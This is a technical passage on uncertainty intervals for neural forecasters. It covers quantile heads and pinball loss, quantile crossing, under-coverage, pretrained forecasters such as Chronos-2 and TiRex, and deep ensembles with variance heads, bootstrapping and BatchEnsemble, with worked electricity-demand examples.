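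Take the demand forecaster that reads the last 168 hours and returns one number for each of the next 24. The developer first chooses the quantile levels. A 90% interval needs 0.05 and 0.95, and most developers add 0.5 so that the median can serve as the point forecast. The output layer then needs 24 × 3 = 72 outputs instead of 24. The training loss adds up the pinball losses over all levels and horizons:

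$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{k=1}^{Q} \rho_{\tau_k}\big(y_{t+h},\, \hat{q}^{(k)}_{t+h}\big)$$

where $t$ runs over the $N$ forecast origins in the training period, $H$ is the number of horizons, $Q$ is the number of levels and $\hat{q}^{(k)}_{t+h}$ is the output for level $\tau_k$ at horizon $h$. Training stops when the same loss on the validation period no longer falls. The 5% and 95% outputs for an hour are then the ends of its 90% interval.

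During training, each example moves an output up or down depending only on whether the outcome was above or below it. An outcome 1,000 megawatts above the output moves it no further than one 10 megawatts above it, so a few faulty meter readings do little damage.

### From linear regression to the Temporal Fusion Transformer

A sample's quantile at a given level is the number that minimises the total pinball loss at that level. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) extended this minimisation to linear functions of the inputs, fitting a separate line for each level. At the median, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so least absolute error regression is a special case.

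James Taylor replaced the linear function with a neural network in 2000, for financial returns. Wen, Torkkola and colleagues (2017), in *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster*, combined this idea with networks designed for sequences. Their forecaster, built at Amazon, returns a matrix with one row per horizon and one column per quantile level. An LSTM condenses the past of the series. A second network combines the result with known future inputs, such as planned promotions, into a summary for each horizon. A third, small network turns each summary into the quantiles for that time step, using the same weights at every horizon. In training, the forecaster produces a forecast from every past time step in a single pass. When Wen and colleagues instead cut each series at one random origin, training became more erratic and the forecasts less accurate.

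They also applied the network to two tasks from the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition. Its average pinball loss was 2.63 for electricity prices and 7.43 for load, compared with 2.72 and 7.45 for the winners. They obtained these results in hindsight, three years after the competition, and the margin for load is tiny.

The competition required 99 percentiles. Wen and colleagues trained only the 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th and interpolated linearly between them. This would be a poor way to get a 90% interval. If the outcome is normally distributed, interpolating between the 1st and 25th percentiles puts the 5th percentile 2.05 standard deviations below the mean instead of 1.64, and the resulting interval would cover about 96% of outcomes. It is better to train the 5th and 95th percentiles directly.

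The Temporal Fusion Transformer keeps the same loss but changes the network in front of it, adding attention, a mechanism that weights past time steps by their relevance to the forecast. As *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) describes, its quantile head is a single linear layer:

$$\hat{q}^{(k)}_{t+h} = w_k^\top \psi_{t,h} + b_k$$

Here $\psi_{t,h}$ is the list of features that the network computes for horizon $h$, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights for level $\tau_k$. This is Bassett and Koenker's linear quantile regression, applied to features learned in training instead of chosen by an analyst. For the hourly electricity consumption of 370 customers, $\psi_{t,h}$ has 160 entries, so the head has only 483 weights for its three levels, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The outer two levels give an 80% interval. The published comparison focuses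 on the losses at the median and the 90th percentile, which don't measure the accuracy of the lower bound.

### Crossing quantiles

The summed loss does not force the outputs for different levels into the right order. Suppose a linear head predicts that, at a temperature of $T$ °C, the 90th percentile of evening demand is 13,600 + 110$T$ megawatts and the 95th is 14,000 + 100$T$. At 20°C the two are 15,800 and 16,000, and at 38°C they are 17,780 and 17,800. In a heatwave of 42°C, hotter than any day in the training period, they become 18,220 and 18,200, so the 95th percentile is below the 90th, which is impossible for a real distribution. If the 5th and 95th percentiles crossed, the interval would have a negative width.

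*Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) distinguishes two causes of quantile crossing. The model may be too rigid to follow the true quantiles, or it may be flexible enough but have errors in its estimated weights. Neural networks are flexible, so estimation error is more likely to be the cause, and crossings tend to appear where there are few training examples.

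**Sorting** is the simplest remedy. At 42°C, the forecaster swaps the two outputs. This always lowers the total pinball loss, whatever the outcome, a result that *An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network* (2024) credits to Fakoor and co-authors. To see why, write the pinball loss as

$$\rho_\tau(y,q) = \tau\,(y-q) + \max(q-y,\,0)$$

Sorting the outputs leaves the sum of the second terms unchanged. The first terms contribute $-\sum_k \tau_k q_k$, which is smallest when the outputs are in the same order as their levels. In the example, sorting lowers the loss by 0.05 × 20 = 1, whatever the demand is. Chernozhukov and colleagues also prove that sorting brings the estimated curve closer to the true one. But the head was still trained without data from 42°C, so its two outputs, now in the right order and 20 megawatts apart, may both be far from the true quantiles.

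A developer can also make crossing impossible by building the outputs from positive increments. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) uses

$$\hat{q}^{(1)} = b, \qquad \hat{q}^{(j)} = b + \sum_{m=2}^{j} \log\!\big(1+e^{\Delta_m}\big)$$

where the network outputs the base $b$ and the unrestricted numbers $\Delta_m$. Each logarithm is positive, so every quantile is above the one before. With a base of 14,500 and increments of 500 and 480, the three quantiles are 14,500, 15,000 and 15,480. *A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation* (2019) instead adds the squared size of each crossing to the training loss. That discourages crossing only at the inputs in the training data, so the one at 42°C could survive.

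Other networks take the quantile level as an input. In *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021), training draws a new random level for each observation and time step, and the network learns to return the quantile at that level. The trained network can produce a quantile at any level, whereas a head with fixed levels generally needs retraining to add one. The average pinball loss over uniformly drawn levels is half the CRPS, so minimizing it fits the whole distribution.

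Taking the level as an input doesn't by itself prevent crossing, because the output need not rise with the level. The 2021 forecaster avoids crossing by drawing many random levels and computing quantiles from the resulting values, which amounts to sorting. *Aurora-X* (2026) has the same kind of head and no constraint against crossing. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) guarantees the order by using a network whose output can only rise with the level. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) models the quantile function as a spline, a smooth curve made of simple pieces, which addresses both retraining and crossing.

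For a single 90% interval, sorting the two predicted quantiles is usually enough. The 5th and 95th percentiles are far apart, so they seldom cross, and frequent crossings would indicate a problem with the network that sorting would not fix.

### Extreme quantiles

An operator planning for rare shortages may want the 99th or 99.9th percentile of demand. These are much harder to learn than the median, because few outcomes lie beyond them. For $n$ independent outcomes with density $f$, the standard error of an estimated quantile is approximately

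$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{q}_\tau) \approx \frac{1}{f(q_\tau)}\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n}}$$

Suppose the training data contain 100 comparable evenings and demand is normal with a standard deviation of 300 megawatts. The standard error is then about 38 megawatts for the median, 63 for the 95th percentile and 112 for the 99th. The formula is unusable for the 99.9th percentile because there is only about a one in ten chance that demand exceeds that percentile on any of the 100 evenings.

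High quantile levels are difficult to train. Networks learn from small batches, and a batch of 64 independent examples has a 53% chance of containing none above the 99th percentile. Each such batch lowers the 99% output slightly, and an occasional example above that output raises it again. High levels also contribute little to the total loss. For the same normally distributed demand, the expected pinball loss of a perfect forecast is 120 megawatts at the median, 31 at the 95th percentile and 8 at the 99th. Because the levels share most of the network's weights, training mainly improves the middle of the distribution. Wen and colleagues note that a developer can give some levels more weight in the summed loss.

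Another approach is to estimate a less extreme quantile and assume a shape for the tail beyond it. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) describes EQRN, a flood-risk forecaster that combines a recurrent quantile network with a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold. If the threshold $u$ is the quantile at level $\tau_0$, the more extreme quantile is

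$$q_\tau = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau_0}{1-\tau}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale of the tail and $\xi$ its heaviness. Going from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile with $\beta$ = 100 megawatts adds about 480 megawatts if $\xi$ is 0.1 and about 745 if it is 0.3. A few exceedances can't distinguish well between these values, so the answer depends heavily on the assumed tail.

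### Under-coverage on new data

Quantile regression tends to cover too few new outcomes even when the model has the right form. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved this for a linear model. In their setting, the outcome is a linear function of $d$ normally distributed inputs plus independent noise, and the regression uses $n$ examples. They let $d$ and $n$ grow together with a small, fixed ratio $d/n$. For any level $\tau$ above one half, the share of new outcomes at or below the fitted quantile then approaches approximately

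$$\tau - \Big(\tau - \tfrac12\Big)\frac{d}{n}$$

whatever the distribution of the noise, provided its density is smooth. For $\tau = 0.95$ and $d/n = 0.1$, this gives 0.95 − 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.905. About 9.5% of outcomes exceed the upper bound, nearly twice the intended 5%. The 5th percentile has the same shortfall by symmetry, and an outcome can't miss both bounds unless they cross, so a nominal 90% interval covers only about 81%.

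The main cause is error in the estimated slopes, which makes the bound too high for some inputs and too low for others. The effects on coverage don't cancel, because lowering a high bound loses more outcomes than raising it by the same amount gains. Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 300 megawatts, and the fitted 95th percentile is 200 megawatts too high on half the evenings and 200 too low on the other half. Coverage is 99.0% on the first half and 83.6% on the second, which averages 91.3%. Bai and colleagues prove that slope errors also reduce coverage for a wider class of data when $\tau$ is above 0.75 and the errors are small. Errors in the constant term can push coverage either way.

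If the output layer has a free constant, minimising the pinball loss puts about 95% of the training outcomes below the 95% quantile output, however badly the rest of the model fits. Coverage on the training data is therefore a poor guide to coverage on new data, so a developer has to measure coverage on later data.

Bai and colleagues then trained networks to predict the 90th percentile on six datasets. The table gives the percentage coverage on test data for a linear model and for networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 512 units. For the last column, they trained only the output layer of the wider network and left the hidden layers at their random starting weights.

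| Dataset | Training examples | Linear | 64 units | 512 units | 512 units, output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| Student achievement | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Bike sharing | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Medical expenditure 19 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
| Medical expenditure 20 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
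| Medical expenditure 21 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

Networks also fall short of the target coverage, as the theorem predicts, and the wider network falls further short on every dataset, but the theorem's formula doesn't predict by how much. The wider network for the bike data has about 273,000 weights, or 31 per example. The formula gives a coverage far below zero for that ratio, while the measured coverage was 87.7%. Even with only the output layer in training, the network for the community data has 513 adjustable weights for 1,599 examples. The formula would give 77%, and the network covered 87.9%. The number of weights therefore doesn't predict a network's coverage. Neither does the number of examples alone, since the largest dataset, the medical one, still has large shortfalls.

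In the extreme case, the network is flexible enough to pass through every training outcome. Its pinball loss is then zero at every level, so its 5% and 95% outputs are equal on the training data and the interval has zero width. Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with more weights than examples. If the noise is symmetric, each trained quantile has about 50% coverage whatever its nominal level.

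None of the six datasets is a forecasting problem, and their test sets were random samples. The training windows of a demand series overlap, so 8,592 of them contain much less information than 8,592 independent examples, and the same network's coverage shortfall is probably larger than on those datasets. Stopping training early limits the shortfall. Conformalized quantile regression corrects the rest by using errors on held-out data to adjust both bounds.

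### Why one quantile head can't signal model uncertainty

In the earlier example of an evening at 38°C, the training period contains only three such evenings. A head fitted to those three alone would minimize the pinball loss by setting its 5% output to the lowest of the three demands and its 95% output to the highest. Demand on a fourth evening from the same distribution would have only a 50% chance of falling between them. With 19 evenings, the range from lowest to highest would have the intended 90% chance of containing the next demand. Fewer examples therefore tend to produce a narrower interval, even though the forecast is less certain and the interval should be wider.

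In practice the network also draws on evenings at 35 or 36°C, so the effect is less stark. But no term in the loss widens the interval where examples are scarce. The width at 42°C is an extrapolation, and it can shrink as easily as grow, as the gap between the two percentiles did in the crossing example. Schweizer and colleagues warn that, because quantile regression leaves out model uncertainty, coverage can degrade under distribution shift even after conformal recalibration. Training several quantile networks and comparing or averaging their outputs restores some indication of model uncertainty, but takes as much compute as an ensemble.

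### Skewed, bounded and changing noise

Quantile heads are most useful when data uncertainty is skewed or otherwise non-normal. For a solar farm on a cloudy morning, the three outputs might be 2, 10 and 60 megawatts, with the upper bound much further from the median than the lower one. A normal distribution would give symmetric bounds, and the lower one could easily be negative. At night all three outputs can go to zero. A linear output layer may still return a slightly negative value, but raising it to zero narrows the interval without reducing coverage, because solar generation can't be negative.

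Wen and colleagues measured how much it can matter to leave the shape of the forecast distribution free. They forecast weekly demand for around 60,000 Amazon products, training on data from before 2016 and forecasting up to 52 weeks ahead from each week of 2016. In one variant, they kept the network but replaced the quantile head with one that predicts the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of demand, which they assumed to be normally distributed. This variant's 80% intervals were on average almost twice as wide as the quantile head's, and its quantiles were slightly too high. A lognormal distribution is already skewed, so apparently it had the wrong kind of skew. Wen and colleagues suspect its tails. Another distribution might have done better, but the forecaster would have had to identify it.

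Quantiles can also be converted directly from one scale to another. If a network predicts the 95th percentile of log sales, exponentiating that prediction gives the predicted 95th percentile of sales. Means need a correction after the same conversion.

A quantile head also easily handles noise that changes with the inputs. The gap between the two bounds can be small at 3 a.m. and large at 6 p.m., because the hour is among the inputs. The head cannot adjust to changes that don't show up in the inputs. If prices become volatile for a new reason, it can widen the interval only to the extent that recent values in the input window look like volatile periods in the training data.

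### Pretrained quantile forecasters

Until recently, a developer had to train a quantile head on the series being forecast or on similar ones. Chronos-2 from Amazon, TimesFM-2.5 from Google, TiRex from the Austrian company NXAI and Moirai 2 from Salesforce are pretrained on large collections of series from many fields. A user supplies recent values from a new series and receives quantiles for the coming time steps, with no further training.

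Heurich, Granz and Landgraf (2026), in *RareCP*, measured the unadjusted 80% intervals of these models on data from GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark. They used a core set of ten datasets and a full set of 22 that includes those ten. The data cover energy, transport, climate, web traffic, finance and demographics. The models forecast one step ahead from the last 64 values. Heurich and colleagues divided widths and interval scores by the standard deviation of the outcomes in each dataset, then averaged over datasets.

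| Model | Coverage, 10 datasets | Width | Interval score | Coverage, 22 datasets | Width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 80% | 0.39 | 0.59 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Moirai 2 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 78% | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Chronos-2 | 76% | 0.38 | 0.64 | 76% | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 83% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 83% | 0.50 | 0.88 |

These averages are good for models that were not trained on the user's data. If the outcomes were normally distributed, an 80% interval that ignored the recent past would be about 2.6 wide on this scale. On hourly electricity consumption, all four models' intervals covered between 80% and 82% of outcomes, and TiRex had the narrowest intervals.

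Chronos-2 covered 76% of outcomes on average, but its coverage varied widely between datasets. On hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition, it covered only 52%. TiRex covered 79% there with the same average width, 0.31, so the intervals of Chronos-2 were mostly in the wrong place or wide at the wrong times. With 7,500 test values, chance can't explain such a gap. On solar output, Chronos-2 covered too much at hourly steps (92%) and too little at ten-minute steps (64%). Changing the time step alone can matter too. On electricity consumption at 15-minute steps, Chronos-2 fell to 74% and TimesFM-2.5 rose to 85%.

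Moirai 2 has the best interval score on the full set, but this owes much to two small datasets on which it under-covered. On weekly births in the United States, it covered 55% of outcomes and still had the best score of the four models, 1.39 against 2.14 for the next best. As with forecaster A, narrow intervals won despite missing much more often than stated. On monthly flows of the Saugeen River in Canada, it covered 64%. The four models' coverages on the river data are all close to multiples of 1/22, which suggests only about 22 test values. The standard error would then be at least 8.5 percentage points, so the 64% may be partly bad luck. Without these two datasets, TiRex has the best average score, about 0.68 against 0.70 for Moirai 2.

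The test set-up also limits how far these results apply to ordinary use. The input window of 64 hourly values covers less than three days, so it excludes electricity demand at the same hour a week earlier, which is among the most useful inputs for forecasting it. An 80% interval uses only the 10th and 90th percentiles, and good coverage at that level doesn't guarantee good coverage at 90% or 98%, where the quantiles are harder to learn.

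## Building intervals with a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble takes several times as much training as a single quantile head, but the spread of its members' forecasts estimates model uncertainty, which a single head does not. Each member usually also has a variance head to account for data uncertainty.

### The procedure

The standard procedure comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Each network returns a mean $\mu_\theta(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2_\theta(x)$ for every time step. To keep the variance positive, the network passes the raw output $a$ through $\log(1+e^a)$ and adds a tiny constant. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, averaged over the training examples. For a group of similar inputs, this loss is smallest when the predicted variance equals the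 mean squared error, so the network learns the typical size of its errors without being given target variances.

The developer trains $M$ such networks, five by default, on the whole training set. Each has its own random starting weights and its own random order of examples. The networks don't interact, so they can train at the same time on separate machines. The forecast is an equal mixture of their normal distributions:

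$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal{N}\big(y;\,\mu_m(x),\,\sigma^2_m(x)\big)$$

A draw from this mixture amounts to picking one network at random and then drawing from its distribution. The quantiles of a mixture have no simple formula, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace it with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance:

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

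The second formula is the law of total variance applied to $M$ networks. The original procedure also included optional adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs chosen to raise the loss. It made no significant difference on ten regression benchmarks.

### A worked example

Suppose five networks forecast a town's electricity demand for tomorrow at 6 p.m. Their means are 98, 100, 101, 103 and 108 megawatts, and their variances are 16, 25, 25, 36 and 25. The average mean is 102 and the average variance is 25.4. The means differ from 102 by −4, −2, −1, 1 and 6, so their variance is 58/5 = 11.6. The total variance is 25.4 + 11.6 = 37.0, which gives a standard deviation of 6.08 and a 90% interval of 102 ± 10.0 megawatts.

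An interval based on disagreement alone would be 102 ± 5.6, which would cover only about 64% of outcomes if the total variance is right. Coverage can be even lower on real data. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks without variance heads to predict the release years of songs, the nominal 80% intervals based on the networks' disagreement contained 20% of the test values.

Their benchmarks also show how much each part of the procedure contributes. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better.

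| Dataset | Five networks, no variance head | One network with a variance head | Five networks with variance heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete strength | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Building energy | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Power plant output | 35.78 | 2.82 | 2.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from the variance head. Adding four more networks helps much less, at least on test data that resemble the training data. The log-likelihood exaggerates the variance head's benefit because it penalizes large misses heavily. The ranking is still plausible, since most of the error is noise in the outcome where training data are plentiful.

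### Training the variance head

Variance heads are awkward to train because a large predicted variance weakens the correction to the mean. The slope of the log-likelihood loss with respect to the mean is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$. Suppose a half-trained network misses demand by 1,000 megawatts in one group of hours and by 100 in another, and its variance head already predicts standard deviations that match these errors. The slopes are 1,000/1,000² = 0.001 and 100/100² = 0.01, so training corrects the badly fitted hours only a tenth as strongly as the others, whereas ordinary squared error would correct them ten times as strongly.

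Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed the consequence on a simple sine wave with almost no noise. After ten million updates, a network with a variance head still fitted only part of the curve and predicted high variance for the rest, as if it were noise. The same kind of network trained on squared error fitted the whole curve within 100,000 updates. In a demand forecaster, this failure would produce wide intervals for hours when demand is predictable, and those intervals might well have good coverage.

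Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing slopes. The slope for the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and setting $\beta = 1$ trains the mean as squared error would. They generally got the best compromise at $\beta = 0.5$, which would give the two groups of hours in the example equal slopes.

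David Nix and Andreas Weigend, who proposed the variance head in 1994, recommended a simpler remedy, a warm-up period in which the variance stays fixed and only the mean trains. In *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) found that a warm-up cured the failure on the sine wave. After the warm-up, training both outputs together worked about as well as keeping the mean fixed. They also recommend regularising the two outputs separately, with a stronger penalty on large weights in one part of the network than in the other. Demand may follow a complicated daily pattern while its noise hardly varies, and a single penalty can't suit both. With a stronger penalty on the variance part, the network learned the sine wave even without a warm-up.

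A variance head can also overfit. If a network is large enough to fit every training outcome exactly, its training errors shrink to zero, and so do its predicted variances. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, avoid this by first training an ordinary network to predict the mean, then fitting the variance on held-out data. Their variance head is a linear function of the network's intermediate layers, because the last layer may have discarded information that matters only for the noise. In a demand forecaster, for example, the last layer may discard a feature that makes demand more erratic without changing its average, because that feature doesn't help predict the mean.

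When predicting the energy of small molecules, this head reached a log-likelihood loss of −3.46, compared with −2.98 for the best network whose mean and variance were trained together. It did worse on polarisability, another molecular property (−1.04 against −1.40). Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see the slow learning that Seitzer and colleagues describe. In their experiments, many existing methods did well if training continued until the mean had converged and the variances were then rescaled using held-out data. It is therefore uncertain how often the first problem occurs in practice, but a warm-up adds little work. Comparing the predicted variances with the squared errors in the validation period is an easy check for the second problem.

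### Mixing distributions or averaging quantiles

Another way to combine the five distributions in the worked example is to average their quantiles. Each bound of the combined interval is then the average of the five corresponding bounds. The table compares this method with the exact mixture and the single normal distribution.

| Way of combining | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mixture | 92.6 to 112.6 | 20.0 |
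| Single normal with the same mean and variance | 92.0 to 112.0 | 20.0 |
| Averaged quantiles | 93.8 to 110.2 | 16.4 |

The exact mixture sits slightly higher than the single normal because one network forecasts 108, well above the others. The difference is small here but would be larger if the networks split into two distant groups. The mixture would then have two peaks, and the normal distribution would have its single peak in the gap between them.

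By contrast, averaging the quantiles of normal distributions gives another normal distribution whose standard deviation is the average of the members' standard deviations, which is 5.0 in the example. Disagreement between the networks affects the centre of the interval but not its width. If the five means were 60, 80, 100, 120 and 150 instead, the interval would be just as wide.

Leaving out the disagreement can nevertheless be right. For any outcome $y$,

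$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y-\mu_m)^2 = (y-\mu_*)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

The average forecast's squared error is therefore smaller than its members' average squared error by exactly the variance of their means. Suppose each network's predicted variance correctly describes its own errors, so that the members' mean squared error over many similar evenings is 25.4. The average forecast then has a mean squared error of 25.4 − 11.6 = 13.8, and an interval of ± 6.1 would be enough for 90% coverage. The mixture adds the 11.6 instead of subtracting it, so its interval of ± 10.0 would cover about 99%.

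Whether mixing makes intervals too wide depends on what the variance heads have learned. If they describe only the noise in the outcome, the disagreement term adds the missing model uncertainty. But Jordahn and colleagues point out that a variance head learns from all the remaining errors, including the network's own mistakes. Variances fitted or rescaled on held-out data already cover those mistakes, so mixing counts them twice. If the networks have overfitted, their variances are too small, and the extra width from mixing helps compensate.

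Schulz, Köhler and Lerch (2026), in *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles*, found this pattern across twelve datasets, seven ways of generating members and three kinds of output: normal distributions, smooth quantile curves and histograms. Two cases illustrate it:

- On Kin8nm, a robot-arm benchmark with 8,192 examples, they drew the members from Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each weight. The members that returned normal distributions were too narrow. Averaging their quantiles gave well-calibrated forecasts, because the average forecast was more accurate than its members. Mixing made the intervals too wide.
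- On Boston housing, with only 506 examples, each member trained on a different random resample of the data and was strongly overconfident. Mixing the normal distributions gave calibrated forecasts, while averaging quantiles corrected only a little of the overconfidence.

Averaging quantiles and using a mixture had the better CRPS about equally often when the members predicted normal distributions or quantile curves. When they predicted histograms, which were more often too wide, averaging quantiles was better in about three cases out of four. It was also better more often on larger datasets. Schulz and colleagues recommend averaging quantiles when the members' forecasts are calibrated or too wide, and considering a mixture when they are too narrow. A developer can tell which applies by measuring each member's coverage in the validation period.

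They also propose a corrected average,

$$Q(\tau) = a + w\sum_{m=1}^{M} Q_m(\tau)$$

where $Q_m(\tau)$ is network $m$'s quantile at level $\tau$. The plain average has $a = 0$ and $w = 1/M$. Fitting both numbers to minimise the CRPS on the validation data lets the method widen, narrow or shift every interval. Both are needed, because changing $w$ alone also moves the centre. Raising it by 10% in the example would give 103.2 to 121.2, and $a = -10.2$ brings this back to 93.0 to 111.0. The fitted version had the best CRPS more often than any other method, although its results varied more when the validation set was small. It applies the same correction to every hour, so it can't widen only the intervals on which the networks disagree.

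### Ensembles of quantile networks

The ensemble members can have quantile heads instead of variance heads, which removes the assumption of a normal distribution and the variance head's training problems. The developer trains several quantile networks and usually averages their outputs at each quantile level. If each network's quantiles are in the right order, the averages are too.

Averaging the networks' quantiles leaves the mean interval width unchanged but can still improve coverage. In the earlier example of under-coverage, errors of 200 megawatts in the 95th percentile reduced its coverage from 95% to 91.3%. If five networks made independent errors of that size, the error of their average would typically be about 89 megawatts, and coverage would rise to about 94.2%. The real gain would be smaller because networks trained on the same data share part of their errors. Schulz and colleagues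 found that averaging quantiles raised coverage in most cases.

To make disagreement between the networks widen the interval, the developer has to mix their distributions instead. One way is to pick a network at random, pick a random level between 0 and 1, record that network's quantile at that level, and repeat this at least a thousand times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the recorded values are the interval's bounds. This requires quantiles at many levels, so a head with only three outputs isn't enough. It is also slower than averaging. For the quantile curves on Kin8nm, mixing by sampling could take more than 100 seconds for 819 test cases, while averaging took milliseconds.

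### Why members differ, and when they agree and are wrong

A neural network's loss has many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves. Stanislav Fort and co-authors argue that different random starts lead to different minima, and that this explains why deep ensembles work well. The resulting networks fit the training data about equally well but can differ where those data are sparse. A linear regression, by contrast, has a single best fit that training reaches from any starting point, so five linear models with different starting weights would make the same predictions even if they had only ten training examples.

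The comparison with linear regression also exposes a gap in the method. Two developers with different samples of past data would get different forecasts, and an ensemble trained on one sample can't reveal this. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, write the forecast of network $m$ as

$$\mu_m(x) = f(x) + \varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{start},m}$$

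where $f(x)$ is the true average outcome, $\varepsilon_{\text{sample}}$ is an error due to the particular training outcomes, and $\varepsilon_{\text{start},m}$ is an error due to that network's random start and order of examples. All members share the first error. If the two errors have variances $v_{\text{sample}}$ and $v_{\text{start}}$, the variance of the average forecast is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_*) = v_{\text{sample}} + \frac{v_{\text{start}}}{M}$$

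The spread of the members estimates only $v_{\text{start}}$. Sluijterman and colleagues used simulated outcomes based on a large protein dataset and found that $v_{\text{sample}}$ was larger than $v_{\text{start}}$ with fewer than 5,000 training examples and still substantial with many more.

The formula also explains why gains shrink as members are added. Suppose both variances are 12 and the noise in the outcome adds 25. The total squared error is then 49 on average for one network, 39.4 for five, 38.2 for ten and 37 for infinitely many. Schulz and colleagues found that two members gave almost half of the best achievable improvement in CRPS and eight gave about 90%, after which each further pair added 1 to 2 percentage points. They recommend ten members. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs, five networks gave 88% of the improvement in log-likelihood over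 one network that ten gave.

The equation for $\mu_m(x)$ leaves out bias, an error that pushes every network in the same direction because they all have the same design and inputs. Adding more networks won't reveal it. In simulations based on the Boston housing data, Sluijterman and colleagues found inputs at which the networks were strongly biased and the intervals for the true average had low coverage. They advise against using the width of such intervals to detect unfamiliar inputs, because the assumptions behind the intervals fail where data are scarce.

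### Bootstrap ensembles

A bootstrap ensemble is meant to include the error due to the training sample. In the simplest version, each network trains on a resample of the data, made by drawing $N$ times at random, with replacement, from the $N$ examples. A resample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, some of them more than once. The networks then differ in their data as well as their starting weights, but each learns from fewer distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse. In tests by Sluijterman and colleagues, the typical error was often around 20% larger with resampling.

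Resampling single windows of a time series would also remove little information, because neighbouring windows overlap almost completely. Resampling whole weeks would remove more, and would better show how much the forecast depends on the particular weeks observed.

Sluijterman and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy with the following procedure:

1. Train an ordinary deep ensemble, and save a copy of each network after 70% of its training.
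2. Simulate a new outcome for each training input by drawing from the network's own predicted normal distribution.
3. Starting from the saved copy, repeat the last 30% of the training on the simulated outcomes.
4. Use the average squared difference between each original network and its retrained version as an estimate of $v_{\text{sample}}$.

Starting from a late copy keeps the network near the same local minimum, so the difference reflects the new outcomes rather than another random start. The original ensemble still makes the forecasts, so accuracy doesn't change. Training takes 30% more compute, and each forecast requires twice as many network runs.

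To test the intervals, they simulated 100 datasets from each of eight benchmarks and measured coverage separately at every input. On six of the eight, the new 80% prediction intervals had coverage closer to 80% than those of ordinary ensembles. On the concrete data, the typical deviation from 80% fell from about 12 percentage points to 9, and the intervals became 8% wider. Intervals for the average outcome, which leave out noise, improved much more. Prediction intervals improved less because noise accounts for most of their width on such data, and the method corrects only the smaller remaining part. For a demand forecaster, the procedure would probably underestimate $v_{\text{sample}}$, because the simulated outcomes in step 2 are independent of each other while real demand errors persist from hour to hour.

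### BatchEnsemble

Ten full networks need ten times the training and memory of one. BatchEnsemble, which Yeming Wen and co-authors introduced in 2020, reduces the cost by letting the members share most of their weights. A layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights $W$. In BatchEnsemble, member $k$ uses

$$W_k = W \circ (r_k s_k^{\top})$$

where $r_k$ and $s_k$ are short lists of numbers that belong to that member, and $\circ$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Each member therefore rescales the rows and columns of a common matrix. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, ten separate networks have 100,000 weights, while ten BatchEnsemble members have 10,000 shared weights and 200 each of their own, or 12,000 in total. All members can also run in a single pass.

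Blørstad and colleagues built BatchEnsemble into a recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time. They compared a ten-member version with an ensemble of ten full networks and with Monte Carlo dropout on two small series, 397 months of US electricity production and ten years of daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. The networks read 12 values and forecast the next five. BatchEnsemble had 10,790 weights, the full ensemble 55,380 and the dropout network 5,538.

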